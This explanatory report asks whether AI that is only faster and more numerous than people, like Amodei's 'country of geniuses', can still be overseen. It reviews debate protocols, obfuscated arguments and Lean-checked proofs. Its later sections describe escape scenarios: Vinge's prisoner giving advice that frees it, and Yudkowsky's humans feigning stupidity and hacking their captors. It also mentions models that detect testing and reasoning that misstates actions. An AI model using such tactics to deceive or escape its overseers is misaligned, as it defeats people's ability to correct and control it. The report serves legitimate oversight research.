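# The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and whether fast, numerous AI is easier to oversee than AI of a higher kind

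## What the phrase describes, and three ways to exceed human intelligence

The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes advanced AI as a population of millions of copies of one expert-level model, all running at the same time and each working many times faster than a person. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the phrase in October 2024 in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If AI exceeds people only in speed and numbers, it may be easier to oversee than an AI that thinks better than any person can, because managers already run large organisations full of specialists who know more than they do. But speed and numbers alone may be enough to make supervision fail.

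### Amodei's definition

The phrase sums up what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". He defines powerful AI by a list of properties, which the 2026 essay repeats almost word for word.

By this definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove, and write difficult software from scratch. It has every interface that a person working at a computer has, so it can browse the internet, order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. It also works as an agent, which means that someone can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it will do the task as a good employee would, asking for clarification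 where necessary. The human supervisor only sets the task and answers those requests.

The other properties are quantities. The computers that trained the model can then run millions of instances, or running copies, of it. Amodei based this number on the computing clusters he expected to exist by about 2027. Each instance absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular kinds of work.

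In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei explains that the speed figure roughly describes the AI systems of that time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips run them faster, and he judged that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. However, the figure measures how fast a model reads and writes, not how fast it finishes a piece of work. If a model writes a page in twenty seconds but has to discard four out of five drafts, it produces usable pages at only a fifth of that speed.

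The 2026 essay adds other numbers without reconciling them. Its central thought experiment has 50 million geniuses. Amodei writes there that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but in the same sentence he gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each human one. The difference is large for a supervisor, because the system would get through a forty-hour week of thinking in four hours at ten times human speed and in eight minutes at three hundred times.

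Amodei also says that the system may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it works with. Cells grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. He includes anything that involves communicating with people among the things that run at a fixed pace, and human review clearly belongs there. When a system has to wait for a person's approval, the delay that Amodei counts as a limit on progress also gives people time for oversight. The length of that delay depends on the work. A new drug has to go through years of trials, while a software change can take effect in seconds. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

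### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), published ten years before Amodei's first essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the ways a mind might outdo ours. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, illustrates them with baking. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

Bostrom's *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagines a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed and sees a friend drop a teacup. To that mind, the cup takes several hours to reach the carpet, leaving time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Amodei's country is much slower. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a half-second fall would seem to last five to fifty seconds.

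A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today. No human group qualifies, but a corporation shows the principle. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. A company can do these things because the work splits into pieces small enough for one person. But no matter how many people it hires, it will never write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move.

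Extra members therefore help only when the work can be divided. They also have to spend effort keeping each other informed, and none of them gets any faster. In an example from the reading-group notes, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Amodei's country has both speed and numbers, so it can spread divisible work over many instances and give the rest to a single fast one.

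People disagree about how much numbers alone add to discovery. In the discussion under the same notes, a commenter called PhilGoetz claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb, or even notice, most of what it produces. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. His count was his own and unpublished, so it is weak evidence. But the shortage of readers he described would be as much a problem for overseers as for scientists. Even if a million AI instances rarely discovered anything important, somebody might still need to check all their work.

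The third form is *quality superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, follows Bostrom in defining it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual example is the difference between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not finish a geometry proof in a thousand years, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees.

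The line between speed and quality is less sharp than it sounds. Bostrom points out in a note that people can in principle solve any computable problem by carrying out the steps of a computer program by hand, very slowly. This doesn't show that a higher kind of mind is only a faster one, because someone can get every step right without knowing what the program is for. To follow an AI's reasoning well enough to oversee it, a person must understand why each step is there and be able to tell whether it is sound, not just reproduce the steps.

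Most of Amodei's list fits easily under these headings. The factor of 10 to 100 is speed, and the millions of instances that can divide up a job belong to the collective form. The tools and the long tasks fit none of the three, but they make the other advantages usable, since a very fast mind that could only answer questions would spend nearly all its time waiting for the next one. The comparison with Nobel Prize winners is harder to place.

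### How clever the geniuses are

Being "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could mean having greater breadth. Nobody is a leading biologist, programmer and novelist at once, so a system that was all three would surpass every living person even if a leading biologist could check everything it produced in biology. The phrase could also refer to height, meaning that the system has ideas in each field that are beyond the best people in it.

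The essays contain some support for breadth. Amodei would accept "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as a name in place of "AGI". His footnote on "intelligence" explains it as a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, which are all things that people do. In the 2026 essay he says that Anthropic's models have progressed from mediocre to strong to very strong coders, and there are human coders at each of these levels.

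Other passages suggest a difference in quality. In the 2024 definition, the system is already more skilled at its work than the most capable people in the world. The 50 million inhabitants of the 2026 thought experiment are "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Later in the essay, Amodei compares a contest between a state that owns the whole country of geniuses and rivals who have nothing like it to a war between humans and mice. Speed and numbers might account for part of that mismatch, but Bostrom uses just such a gap between species to explain quality. Near the end of the essay, Amodei also writes of billions of intelligences that are much smarter than humans at everything.

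Neither essay settles where the advantage comes from. Amodei had little need to, because he is asking what such AI could do for the world or to it. The source of the advantage hardly matters for that question, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to supervise the system.

This report tests a modest reading of the phrase, which supposes that a top human expert, given enough time, could follow every idea any instance has. The report calls this the *no-leap assumption*. Amodei does not claim it, and several of his sentences from 2026 are hard to reconcile with it. Whether it still fits the models of 2026 is a separate question. The assumption is useful because it isolates speed and numbers. If people could not oversee even an AI whose every thought they could in principle understand, then oversight can fail without a higher kind of mind. If they could oversee such an AI, there would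 be a stronger case for worrying about the leap to a higher kind in particular.

The words "given enough time" make the assumption weaker than it may sound. An instance that runs at 100 times human speed does twenty working weeks of thinking in an eight-hour day. An expert who can check such work in a tenth of the time a human would need to do it takes two weeks to check that one day's output, and by then the instance has gone on to other work. The assumption guarantees that the expert would eventually succeed, but the answer may come too late to be useful.

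### What oversight requires

In this report, human oversight means that people see what a system does, understand it well enough to judge it, and can stop or correct it in time. Suppose an agent rewrites part of a bank's payment software and makes a mistake that would send some payments to the wrong account. To catch this, somebody has to look at the change, recognise the mistake, and block the change before the bank starts using it.

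Large numbers make it hard to see everything the AIs are doing. If ten thousand instances submit software changes on the same day, people will not read most of them. Speed makes it hard to intervene, because a change may already be running, with other instances building on it, before a reviewer has read the first page. And if an AI of a higher kind of intelligence wrote the change, a reviewer may still be unable to tell whether it is sound, however long she studies it.

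These effects overlap. An instance that works a hundred times faster also produces a hundred times as much to read in the same time, so speed makes seeing harder too and leaves less time for understanding. A system of higher quality could interfere with all three parts, since it might work out what its overseers look at and what would make them stop it. But only higher quality can make the work permanently impossible for people to understand. Under the no-leap assumption, people can always understand the work given enough time, and the hopeful case depends on this. The opposing case is that they would seldom have enough time, or would never look at the right piece of work.

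Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and Fortune (2026) opened its report on the second essay with his warning that such AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century. His remedies mostly concern the model and the industry. He wants developers to train the model on a written constitution of values, study its internal workings (interpretability), monitor models in live use, and publish the problems they find. He also wants laws that require companies to be open about all this. The essay contains no plan for people to review what the millions of instances produce. The closest it comes is a remark that powerful AI may need more direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. That remark concerns weapons and strategic decisions, and is meant to restrain the few people who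 would command them.

Working on the model itself makes sense because all the instances run on the same trained network. A flaw that researchers find and repair in one copy is repaired in every copy, so a larger population adds no extra work. But a model can behave differently in different circumstances, as Amodei stresses, and millions of instances will meet a great many circumstances. Tests before release may miss the ones in which the model behaves badly. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise during some evaluations that it was being tested, and a model that knows this might behave better than it otherwise would.

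Monitoring during use has to keep pace with the output, which Amodei thinks requires automation. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, and in some of its models they account for close to 5 percent of the running cost. These classifiers can scale with the volume of output, which a staff of human readers could hardly do, but they look for only one kind of content. A broader check would need AI systems that judge the work of other AI systems. Amodei is wary of relying on AIs to keep each other in check, because companies across the industry train their models in similar ways, perhaps even from a handful of base models, so the safeguards may fail together. This is a greater worry when one copy of a model checks another copy's work.

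Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, and they have defined it in two ways that correspond to different halves of the question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei wrote as first author with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, brought the term into use. It defines the problem as making a system respect the parts of its objective that people can check only occasionally because frequent checks are impractical. Its example is a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. The robot's owners could easily judge each case, but they can't be asked about every object on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, instead defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The country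 of geniuses under the no-leap assumption is close to the robot's case, but with millions of robots and very little time to check them. An AI of higher quality presents the hardest form of the problem Bowman and colleagues describe. The term now covers methods for both problems, which let a weaker or slower overseer supervise a system that outperforms it, usually with help from other AI.

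## Why human-like experts might remain checkable

People might be able to oversee a large workforce of fast AI experts because checking work tends to take less effort than producing it. Under the no-leap assumption, a human expert could follow each piece of work that an instance produces. An overseer can usually divide a large job into pieces small enough for one person to judge. If all of this holds, a person can verify work that she could not have produced in the same time.

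Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 may take more than twenty divisions, but checking the answer, 83 times 97, takes one multiplication. A programmer may spend days tracking down a fault that a colleague can confirm in a minute once shown the line.

Other claims are harder to confirm. If an instance reports that a program has no security holes, a reviewer cannot confirm this by reading one line, or even a hundred. The same is true of a claim that a plan is the best available. The favourable argument therefore needs a way to make these claims easy to check too, and a reason to think that experts could follow the pieces.

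### Whether people could follow anything at all

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that anyone can understand. In his view, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can use computers to make up for a lack of either. If he is right, the no-leap assumption is true of every possible AI. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would not exist as a separate kind of mind, and every advanced AI would be at most a much faster version of a human thinker with more memory.

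The theory of computation gives this view some support. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that one simple machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever Turing's machine does. Bostrom's note about working through programs by hand relies on the same fact.

But a clerk who worked through a chess program this way, at one operation per second, would need almost 32 years for a billion operations, which a modern processor does in about a second. He would eventually arrive at a strong move without knowing why it was strong. If the program contained an error, he would carry that out too.

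This reply does not refute Deutsch, who is talking about explanations and would say the clerk could work out the reasons for the move if he kept at it. But nobody has shown that every sound idea has an explanation short enough for a person to absorb in a lifetime, let alone before a software change goes live. *Superintelligence 5* similarly distinguishes what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it could do indirectly, by first building one of the other forms. All the forms may eventually be able to do the same things, but an overseer has to work with what she can do now.

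So universality gives an overseer very little practical help. She needs a way to catch errors in work she does not understand as a whole.

### How a small check can settle a large question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such a method six years before Amodei wrote of a country of geniuses. Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the developers train both debaters to win. The method depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, training should teach the debaters to be honest, and afterward the developers can often use the answer without running the debate.

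The paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. The judge can't tell from that answer alone whether a better destination exists, so Bob, who wants to win, offers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for one destination would include the weather, the beaches, the cost and much else. The judge hears only one line of argument, but each debater had a strong incentive to attack the other's weakest point.

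Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small example, there are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but Alice claims there are 19. She must then say how many of the 19 are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that count in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

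| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

Alice now has to maintain that 57 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 times 19 and awards the win to Bob. At each step, the judge only checked that Alice's two counts added up to her previous one, and at the end she tested a single number. She never learned the true counts of primes. Six halvings were enough for 64 numbers, and forty would be enough for about a trillion.

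The same approach suits the kind of work Amodei's instances would do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI writes a large pull request, a proposed change to a body of software, and another looks for flaws in it. The reviewing AI says that a function returns a wrong value. The coding AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewing AI disputes one step of the trace, where the function relies on a software library. After another exchange, the dispute depends only on which version of that library the company is running. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

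Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives a measure of how far this could go. Suppose the judge can only do computations whose length grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. Alone, she can answer only questions she can work out within that limit. If one AI gives her evidence, she can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them, such as what the factors of 8,051 are. If two AIs debate at moderate length and both play perfectly, she can settle every problem in a far larger class called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical number of steps. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if neither player made a mistake.

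Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve all such problems. In the theory, the debaters' skill limits the answers, because even a weak judge is good enough.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), works out how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. It treats a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads which gate he named, looks up its output and two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. This comes to about 23 bits of reading for a computation with a million gates, and only about ten more for one with a billion.

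This result is hopeful for overseeing fast AI because it suggests that an instance could do vastly more work on a question without taking much more of the judge's time. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the judge only has to check one trivial piece of logic. Each question also needs its own debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training AI systems to predict the judge's verdict in most cases, but people would then have to trust those predictions.

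Real judges would also have to decide disputes on subjects they know nothing about. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that is new to the judge. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to one small inference. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique. They disagree only about whether it follows that the free functor is unique, and a judge who has never heard of functors can see that it does.

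The judge is in a better position than the clerk with his chess program. Neither understands the whole, but the judge has help from a debater who does and who gains by telling her where the error is.

Irving and colleagues expected the functor example to make readers uneasy, and they had doubts of their own. One debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a flaw the other fails to point out. Judges may cling to what they already believed. Many real conclusions also depend on weighing several pieces of weak evidence together, and a debate that follows only one of them may give the wrong result. Researchers cannot determine from theory how well people would cope with these problems, so they have run debates with human and AI judges.

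### When nobody can find the faulty step

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie. Debate can fail without that knowledge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know contains a mistake, but neither can find it. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

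Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has publicly identified. Quick tests can prove that such a number has factors without revealing them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. He picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. His honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she would have to factor the number to say which. If she guesses, and he keeps dividing the range she picks, the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor. The judge will check that range, find nothing wrong, and may side with the dishonest debater.

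The dishonest debater can also reverse the tactic by claiming that his opponent's proof must contain an error somewhere, though he can't tell where. The judge then has two long arguments, and nearly every step she checks in either is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, because they managed to construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues for that claim, then repeats this many times with other claims. By the end, several of his claims are probably false, and he can derive a wrong answer from them without knowing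 which ones are false. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

Honest arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out the honest arguments for some of the physics questions, each reached around thirty claims before they had expanded half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single claim to reach the right verdict, which they thought was probably too much to expect. They concluded that debate can vindicate an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few. They thought many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

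All the debaters in these experiments were human, so obfuscation does not require an intelligence of a higher kind. A human judge could follow every step of an obfuscated argument and still not know whether to believe the conclusion. If the no-leap assumption holds, humans can check each piece of work, but they may still be unable to find an error among thousands of sound pieces.

Barnes and Christiano also point to a difficulty with cutting expert work into pieces. An expert can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Her confidence may come from long experience and a feel for the subject. An AI that thought exactly like a human expert would presumably have such hunches too. Another expert might well share one of them, but breaking it into small steps could make the argument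 so long that even the AI might be unable to find a mistake in it.

### Two attempts to repair debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out the complete reasoning behind her answer, in steps so small that a careful person could judge each of them. Her opponent can then check the steps one at a time and report the first bad one, so he never has to solve a problem that is beyond him. The human judge rules only on the disputed step. The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the reasoning is.

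They give the example of an AI that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. Having an expert read every contract in full during training would be far too expensive. With their method, a person would read a fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

The drawback is the amount of writing required. For the pull request, the coding AI would have to document how and why every part of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Fast instances might be able to do this. But the method doesn't help if the reasons behind a piece of work don't break down into steps a person could judge, as with the expert's hunch.

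Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 method, does not need the complete write-up. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, but does not have to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The debate ends with a human judgement that tests Bob's estimates.

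Suppose that Alice has made ten subclaims, one of which is false, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice can only guess which one to challenge, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the false subclaim from both of them. A flaw that neither debater can find therefore helps Bob, whereas it helped the dishonest debater in the earlier form of debate.

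This creates a problem for honest provers, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their subclaims change slightly. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to eliminate the majority, so the conclusion can withstand some doubt about each one. Small doubts matter much more in a long proof, where every step must be right. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is only about 37 percent.

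The method tends to reject unstable arguments. People would lose some correct answers as a result, but a dishonest prover would not gain from the instability.

Other gaps remain between the theorem and a working system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough Bob exists, but their procedure for constructing him requires the right answers in advance, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The bound on his computing effort also grows roughly eightfold with every extra subclaim in a round, which limits Alice to a handful at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them. The method also does not deal with systematic errors in human judgement or with debaters who hide information in their subclaims. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which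 three of the current authors found and corrected.

Mathematical arguments are rarely stable, so the paper suggests that debaters could instead write their mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

### Checking 722 mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI has since tried computer-checked proofs on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented new results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, which produced the release's 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. Many, but not all, of the proofs also have a version in Lean,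 a programming language for mathematics.

A Lean file contains an exact statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how quickly, or why. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem in the file is true, provided the program works properly and nobody has added extra axioms. Obfuscation cannot get a flawed proof accepted, because the program checks every step, however long the proof is.

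Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry" in place of the missing steps, and a reader can search for that word. When OpenAI published ten earlier results from its model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, Quartz reported that the files contained no instance of "sorry".

However, Lean does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose the Lean version of a theorem accidentally applies only to numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the proof is easy and Lean accepts it, but it establishes nothing of interest. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, including every definition it relies on. This is especially important when the AI translates the problem into Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account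 of the August results, in which people used the model to prepare the manuscripts and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

Comparing the statements is still far less work than checking the proof, since a theorem may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. Mathematicians also have to decide whether a result is new, whom it should credit and whether it matters, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out about the August release. None of this requires them to understand why the theorem is true, so they could end up certain of a result that nobody can explain.

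Checking is much slower when there is no Lean proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which in February presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. For major results, expert review can take months or even years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A proof that took the equivalent of three hours of machine thinking could therefore keep human experts busy for a year, even if they can understand every line of it.

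On 7 October 2026, the day after the release, mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI says some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and it has promised to publish corrections as new versions. It consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work. The group says the collection includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI calls the group independent, but Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed it.

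The Lean proofs are the best evidence so far that people can check work they don't understand and could not have produced as quickly. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because mathematicians can state exactly what a proof must establish. Programmers can do something similar for parts of a program if they write down precisely what those parts must do. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a good business plan or a wise treatment policy, and a country of geniuses would do a lot of that kind of work.

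### Why the reasoning has to be readable and truthful

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an AI's output directly and judging the process that produced it. Checking a proof with Lean judges only the output. Someone who hires an accountant relies more on the process, since she probably can't check the accounts but can find out how the accountant was trained and how he works. People judge most expert work by a mix of both.

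An overseer needs to know more about the process when she can tell less from the output. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. The advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, the instructions they give a model, but International Business Times, citing *Scientific American*, reports that OpenAI did not publish them. The missing information matters little for a theorem with a sound Lean proof. It would matter more for an agent that had spent a week reorganising a company's computer systems, because the company would want to know why the agent had made each change and whether it had considered alternatives.

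Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read this text or have another AI read it. The text is useful for oversight only if people can understand it and it is truthful. An agent could write, in clear language, that it was opening a connection to another computer to install an update when it was in fact copying confidential files.

The debate methods also need readable arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras name this as a key limitation of doubly-efficient debate, which works only if the AI can set out its reasoning in a form that careful people could judge. The argument doesn't have to match the AI's private reasoning, though. Barnes and Christiano observe that even an honest debater may reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a different argument for the judge. If that argument is sound, it can show that the answer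 is right, but not what the AI was trying to achieve.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Astra's ideas may still be ones that experts could follow, since a model can think in ways people would easily understand and yet write down too little of its thinking for anyone to judge it. Overseers could still check its proofs in Lean or test its code, but they would find it harder to tell why it acted as it did.

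## Why speed and numbers might be enough to escape supervision

Debates and computer-checked proofs help an overseer only if the AI submits its work and waits for a verdict. An AI trying to escape supervision would avoid both. Several writers have argued that it could succeed without any ideas beyond human understanding, because it could think faster than its overseers or outnumber them.

### A prisoner with slow guards

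The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could safely examine and use their results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied that this would not work. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years, as the readers experienced time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

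At a million times human speed, the prisoner could spend almost two years on its next message while a guard spends a minute typing. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, it would have an hour and forty minutes. Most people would argue much better if they had that long to prepare every reply.

Time alone isn't enough to escape, though. People serving life sentences have decades to plan, and few get out. Vinge's prisoner has a better chance because its masters want its advice and intend to act on it. But it can learn about them only as fast as they type, so a thousand years of its thinking might be based on less than nine hours of conversation. The masters could also limit what they ask for. If they accept only mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the prisoner has little opportunity to give advice that would free it.

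Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than added speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Vinge believed that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, but the no-leap assumption leaves only the weak form.

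The weak form could still get far ahead of us, because people build on what they already know in a way that dogs do not. Physicists took a little over two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Equally able physicists running at 100 times human speed would do that much thinking in a little over two years, if they had the observations they needed. Newton could presumably have learned Einstein's theory from a patient teacher, but he would have been a poor supervisor for people who already used it.

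### Half a billion years in three days

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, puts a whole civilisation in the prisoner's position. Humanity lives inside a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, who make contact by changing the brightness of the stars, one star per second. Their first message has about four million bits and turns out to be a picture of a five-dimensional world. The next picture comes ten years later. Thousands of years pass before people realise that the creatures in the pictures are trying to teach them the word "rock".

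The humans pretend to be stupid while they study the aliens' psychology, and they persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then break into alien computers, send orders to alien laboratories, and trick someone into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines, all without the aliens suspecting anything.

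Speed matters at almost every step, but Yudkowsky also gives his humans other advantages.

| Step in the story | What speed contributes | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the aliens' physics | Ten years to study each picture | Most of the world's scientists, in a population with an average IQ of 140 |
| Winning internet access | Ages to plan each reply | Aliens who are easy to fool |
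| Learning from the aliens' physics papers | A long time to read each one | Twenty extra Einsteins |
| Solving the aliens' version of protein folding | A century of work, in a fraction of an alien second | Exceptional scientists |
| Building the first machines | Very little | Alien laboratories and an alien helper |

In this world, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. By the time of the escape, most of humanity is in frozen storage and only nine "supergeniuses" work at a time, though a hundred million people take a turn over the ages. The large population therefore matters mainly because it supplies a long succession of workers. Yudkowsky credits the escape to the humans being both smarter and faster than the aliens. His main subject was how much a mind could deduce from very little data, so the story was not meant as a pure test of speed.

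The humans' speed is also far beyond anything in Amodei's definition. Three days for the aliens are half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. At 100 times human speed, the humans would get only ten months out of those three days. They might learn a good deal about their captors in that time, but they would not have generations of geniuses to work on it.

The last row of the table is the most useful to an overseer. Until the tiny machines exist, the humans depend on laboratories that work at the aliens' pace. An alien technician could have questioned the order, and the helper could have asked what was in the vials. At this stage the humans' speed gives them no protection against a suspicious alien, and they succeed because nobody is suspicious.

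### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them, even if they were no cleverer or faster than people. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a human could do remotely from a computer. He then estimates how many copies its developer could run, using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such a system would need.

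Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that developers need 10^30 arithmetic operations to train the first human-level system, and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second to work at human speed. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same hardware could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

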